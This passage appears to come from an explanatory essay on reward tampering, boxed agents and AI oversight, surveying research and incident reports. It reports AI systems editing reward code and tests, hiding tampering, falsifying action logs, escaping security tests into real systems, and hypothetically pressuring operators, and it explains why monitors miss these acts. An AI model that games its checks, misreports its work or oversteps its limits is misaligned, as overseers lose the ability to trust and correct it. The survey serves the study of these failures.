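- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nothing tampers with the computer that runs BoMAI.

There is little evidence for the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs on a public leaderboard of simple tasks used more memory for larger environments, but those tasks are much simpler than accurately modelling a room with a person in it.

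Cohen and colleagues point out that every result in computer science assumes an untampered computer. But in most of those results, the program has no incentive to cause tampering. BoMAI shares a room with someone who can touch its hardware, and it might persuade that person to edit its memory during the episode. The room's walls don't prevent this, so the design still needs something like the boundary condition around the computer itself.

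BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent it from carrying out the threat by doing nothing after he leaves.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long BoMAI takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that an open door means no more reward, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but their argument for this is informal.

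A leak would give BoMAI a motive to act outside only if the effects could return before the episode ended. Otherwise, BoMAI would gain no reward by sending a message out, although the message might still do harm. If the leak runs in both directions, the true environment is no longer benign. The memory assumption is then false, because the true environment can't need more memory than itself, and the theorem no longer applies.

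Even then, BoMAI would not always use the leak. Suppose 100 steps remain and honest work earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 60. BoMAI could contact someone outside who might raise its reward to 1 per step after 20 steps. If the attempt fails, the operator opens the door at that point and the remaining rewards are 0. The plan's expected reward is 20 × 0.6 + 80p, where p is the chance of success, so it beats honest work when p is above 60%.

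BoMAI might also fail to notice the leak, because as long as nobody has used it, a model without the leak fits the history equally well and the memory penalty favours that model. But if a message got out by accident and changed a reward, that model would start to lose its advantage.

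## What AI systems do when their scoring and hardware are within reach

BoMAI's guarantees hold only if nothing tampers with its computer. But developers now routinely give AI systems access to files, program code and networks, sometimes including the code that scores the systems' own work. Most of the evidence about what happens then comes from language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further, often with reinforcement learning.

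### Reward code and a stored chess game

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned minor forms of cheating would tamper with its reward. The training tasks began with flattery and led up to marking unfinished work as complete. The researchers then gave the model a task where, for the first time, it could edit its own reward code. According to Ozer, Erenay and Berber's *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), the model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven of them. The AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) gives the number as 8 of 33,000. His figure is close to the number of hidden cases, so the two counts may use different definitions of tampering.

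The rate was low even though the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage tampering. The experiment shows that one kind of cheating can lead to another, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

In 2025, Palisade Research had reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, play chess against a strong program. The models could also access the computer that stored the game, and some changed the stored position instead of playing on. Ozer and colleagues note that this happened when ordinary play seemed unlikely to succeed. Changing the position satisfies the earlier game-playing program's record goal, but not the game goal. The behaviour doesn't show which goal a model had, because an instruction to win can be read loosely enough to allow editing the board.

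### When a model's own grade is its reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small language models direct control of their reward. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats kept stimulating their own brains through implanted electrodes.

Suppose a model earns 0.2 on average for an honest answer and always earns 1 for a false grade, and each later reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Giving itself full marks forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Answering honestly once and cheating from then on is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Africa and Ting prove that an honest step always reduces the total reward by at least 1 − r, where r is the most that honest work can earn per step. This result is about the best possible policy, so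 they ran an experiment to see whether training would produce that policy.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: simple arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. The experiment compared three set-ups. Grade inflation is the average grade the model gives itself minus the average quality of its work.

| Set-up | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
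| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | An outside score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | About 0.55 |
| Self-grading | Yes | Its own grade | About 0.92 |

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its work stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control set-up. The honest set-up shows that much of this inflation was overconfidence, and only the remaining 0.37 or so came from the model's control of its reward. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Cheating didn't always replace the task, since Mistral still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades.

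A model can learn to do this without knowing what a reward is. Africa and Ting used a standard training method called REINFORCE, which changes the network's weights θ after each response by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(response),

where α is a small step size, r is the reward, b is a running average of recent rewards, and the last factor is the direction that makes the response more likely. Suppose recent rewards average 0.6. A bad summary with a grade of 1 gives r − b = 0.4, so the update makes both the summary and the grade more likely. An honest grade of 0.2 gives −0.4, so the update makes honesty less likely. AIXI reads the reward in its percept and plans to increase it, whereas here r only scales the update, and the network need not receive it as input at all.

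Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two small models and one very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might avoid manipulation or do it more subtly.

### Cheating and misunderstanding can look alike

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned older grid-world tests into text for language models. One was the tomato garden with the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26, but its hidden reward, which measures how well it really did, was 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

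The gap looks like the behaviour of Ring and Orseau's agents with a delusion box. But the prompts showed only the grid, the model's own symbol and the available actions, so GPT-5-mini may not have had enough information to work out that its task was to water tomatoes. Çağatan and Zhao tested this possibility in a boat race by telling one model to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so the missing instruction explained a good part of its failure. It still did much worse than another model, which scored 48.42 without the instruction.

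Good behaviour can be just as misleading. In a test of whether a model resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden reward of 41.27, but it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and concluded that it must have picked the object up.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. This widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the models settled on a behavior that earned observed reward before they found a safer one.

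### Agents that edit their own harness

A harness is the software around a language model that runs it, gives it tools, stores its memory and often scores its work. Self-improving agents rewrite their harness, test the new version and keep it if it scores well. They resemble Orseau and Ring's space-embedded agent, whose program proposes its own successor. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on test results instead of proofs.

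In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for edits that made results look better than they were or broke other rules. In their opening example, two lines in a long, mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the harness saves it. Other edits tamper with how the harness runs an agent, selects the best version or passes information to the next one.

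| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ScientistOne doesn't evolve its harness, but its agents can change the workspace in which they do their tasks.

These percentages come from an audit by the language model GPT 5.6 Luna, which makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting pairs of tampering and harmless edits in real records. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent, it would flag at least one edit in 48% of iterations that contain ten harmless edits and no tampering. This may overstate the problem, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, and AFlow's low figure shows that Luna doesn't flag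 everything. Still, the true rates could differ a lot from those in the table.

The audit also counts tampering regardless of intent, so an edit that drops failed tests from a report counts even if it is a careless mistake. This makes the audit poor evidence about motives, but a mistake can have the same effect on selection as deliberate tampering. If a bug raises a version's score, the system may keep that version and build on it. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations remained through runs of 80 to 100 iterations, and the final best agents contained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM.

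### A false boundary around a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were therefore told of a boundary between the test and the internet that did not exist, which is a different boundary from the one around a model's own memory and computation.

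In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning generally described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) largely accepted these statements. The September assessment withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the model had discounted evidence that the internet was real.

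Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly identified the output as such a sign.

A Bayesian learner can also start out strongly believing it is in a simulation, but it should give up that belief as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely from a real system as from a simulated one. If the outputs are independent, ten of them make the odds about even, and 20 make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. A *perfect* replica is harder to rule out, because it would produce the same outputs. In another of the incidents, a research model decided after extensive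 tests that it was inside a complete copy of the internet. The best evidence against this was that nobody was likely to have built such a copy.

AIXI would not distinguish the real internet from a perfect replica, because the programs for both produce the same percepts. An agent that cares only about receiving the flag has no reason to distinguish them either. The difference matters only to an agent with a goal about the world, such as not damaging other people's computers. At five points in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of these steps was itself harmful.

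Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence to find out how much the model's beliefs mattered. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger signs of a real internet raised that share to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, as before. When a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore took account of whether the target was real, but it changed its behavior only when it was nearly certain.

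Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The software's handling of memory may also have mattered. When the record of a long task no longer fits into a model's working memory, the software replaces it with a summary. After the first replacement, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged possible real-world harm when researchers questioned it. After the second, it did so in about 40% of its answers, and later in about 30%. AIXI always has its full history, so it cannot be affected in this way.

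The other incidents had somewhat different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, evidence that the company was real made little difference, but a clear note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone, so a model with no way to stop may look more determined than it is.

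Anthropic assessed its own models from a few incidents, often using other language models to classify the results. The replays also contained the models' earlier actions, which may have made them more likely to continue. In newly built simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, though any model that believed it was in a simulation during those tests was correct.

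The models' bias towards believing they are in a simulation may come from training, since most training environments are simulated. Anthropic didn't find a single cause, but found that training Mythos 5 on more tasks that reward appropriate limits reduced biased reasoning.

The bias also affected oversight. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. When a monitor relies on the model's account of its situation, the model is writing part of the monitor's input.

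In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ozer and colleagues report that the agents were looking for solutions to the test and used outside information to improve their results. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of these attempts succeeded.

### Does training make systems pursue reward?

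In the 2022 essay that one of Cohen's interviewers cited, Turner disputes the idea that trained systems want reward, which this cheating might suggest. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If rewarded for eating pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner argues that methods such as REINFORCE are unlikely to produce an agent like this, because reward only strengthens whatever computations came before it.

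In a later defence, Turner separates reward optimisation from specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to satisfy the test. A model games the specification if it writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. It optimises reward if it overwrites the reward function so that it always returns the highest number. Turner says nearly all observed cheating is specification gaming, and cites the low rate of tampering in Denison's experiment as support.

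Turner has given up one of his original arguments, that a system would develop its main goals before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about getting it. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He would consider this prediction wrong if a system trained in the ordinary way chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

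One objection is that although REINFORCE doesn't build a model of the world, the network it trains might learn to plan, and its plans might include the grader. The update formula therefore doesn't rule out a reward optimiser.

Other critics doubt that the distinction matters much in practice. A system that corrupts its tests is dangerous whether or not it would also overwrite the reward stored in memory, and after training there may be no stored reward to overwrite. The distinction can also be hard to draw. One model that had to make a program faster altered the timer so that the measured time was zero. Whether this is reward tampering depends on whether the timer belongs to the reward function or only supplies its input.

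But the distinction affects the choice of remedy. Better tests may be enough if a system has merely learned to exploit bad ones, but if it pursues the signal itself, its designers need above all to protect the signal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a task's grader rewards the intended behaviour, the task can't be used to distinguish a model that aims for its grader's approval from one that aims to do what its developers intend. Cohen's video games likewise couldn't be used to distinguish a score-seeker from a fair player. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

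The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the automated grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two. Describing only what the grader rewarded would not have worked, because a model might infer that its users or developers wanted the same thing.

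Researchers tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to require it.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
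| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while the relative weight given to users, developers and an invented European law changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one known authority, and in short coding tasks the method identified that authority every time.

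The results come from models without safety training on particular kinds of tasks, and the documents might have affected more than the intended beliefs. The results are still much better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering its grader. A model that does consider its grader may behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

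This seems to weaken Turner's position without refuting it. The late copy acted on its beliefs about reward, not just out of a habit that reward had strengthened. But where it broke its promise, it believed the grader rewarded *completing* the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. It also didn't try to alter the reward signal. The method can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

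Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers such systems more likely than AIs that secretly pursue control of the world, and easier to defend against. A reward-seeker may care only about the reward for its present actions, so separate copies generally have no common goal. This focus on present reward resembles the short horizon Cohen proposed as a protection. Redwood Research still expects vastly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk.

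### Write access and knowledge of the machine

Africa and Ting changed what a model could control, while Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed. If behaviour changes only because a model gained access to its score, the model doesn't need to understand how the scoring works, because training can strengthen a useful edit just as it strengthens any other action. But if behaviour follows the model's beliefs about the grader, the model must represent the grader in some way.

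Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

A grader is still not the hardware that runs the model. Language models have learned a great deal about hardware from text, including that a heavy object can crush a computer and that a fault can corrupt memory. AIXI starts without this text and would have to infer all this from its own percepts. A language model can also learn from other people's accidents, which Bensinger thought AIXI could not do. This should make a language model much less likely to drop an anvil on its own computer, provided it can identify that computer.

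That last step doesn't always happen. The early version of Opus 4.6 knew enough about networks to attack a machine, but it still cut off its target by giving that machine an address another machine was using. General knowledge of computers also makes tampering easier to think of, as Cohen expected.

Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether a model represents the hardware it runs on. They could teach two copies of the model opposite facts about which of two servers stores their memory, then give both a task that requires shutting one server down. If each copy spared the server it believed to be its own, this would be evidence that it had located itself in the world. If both shut down the same server, access to the machines would not have been enough to make them treat either one as part of themselves.
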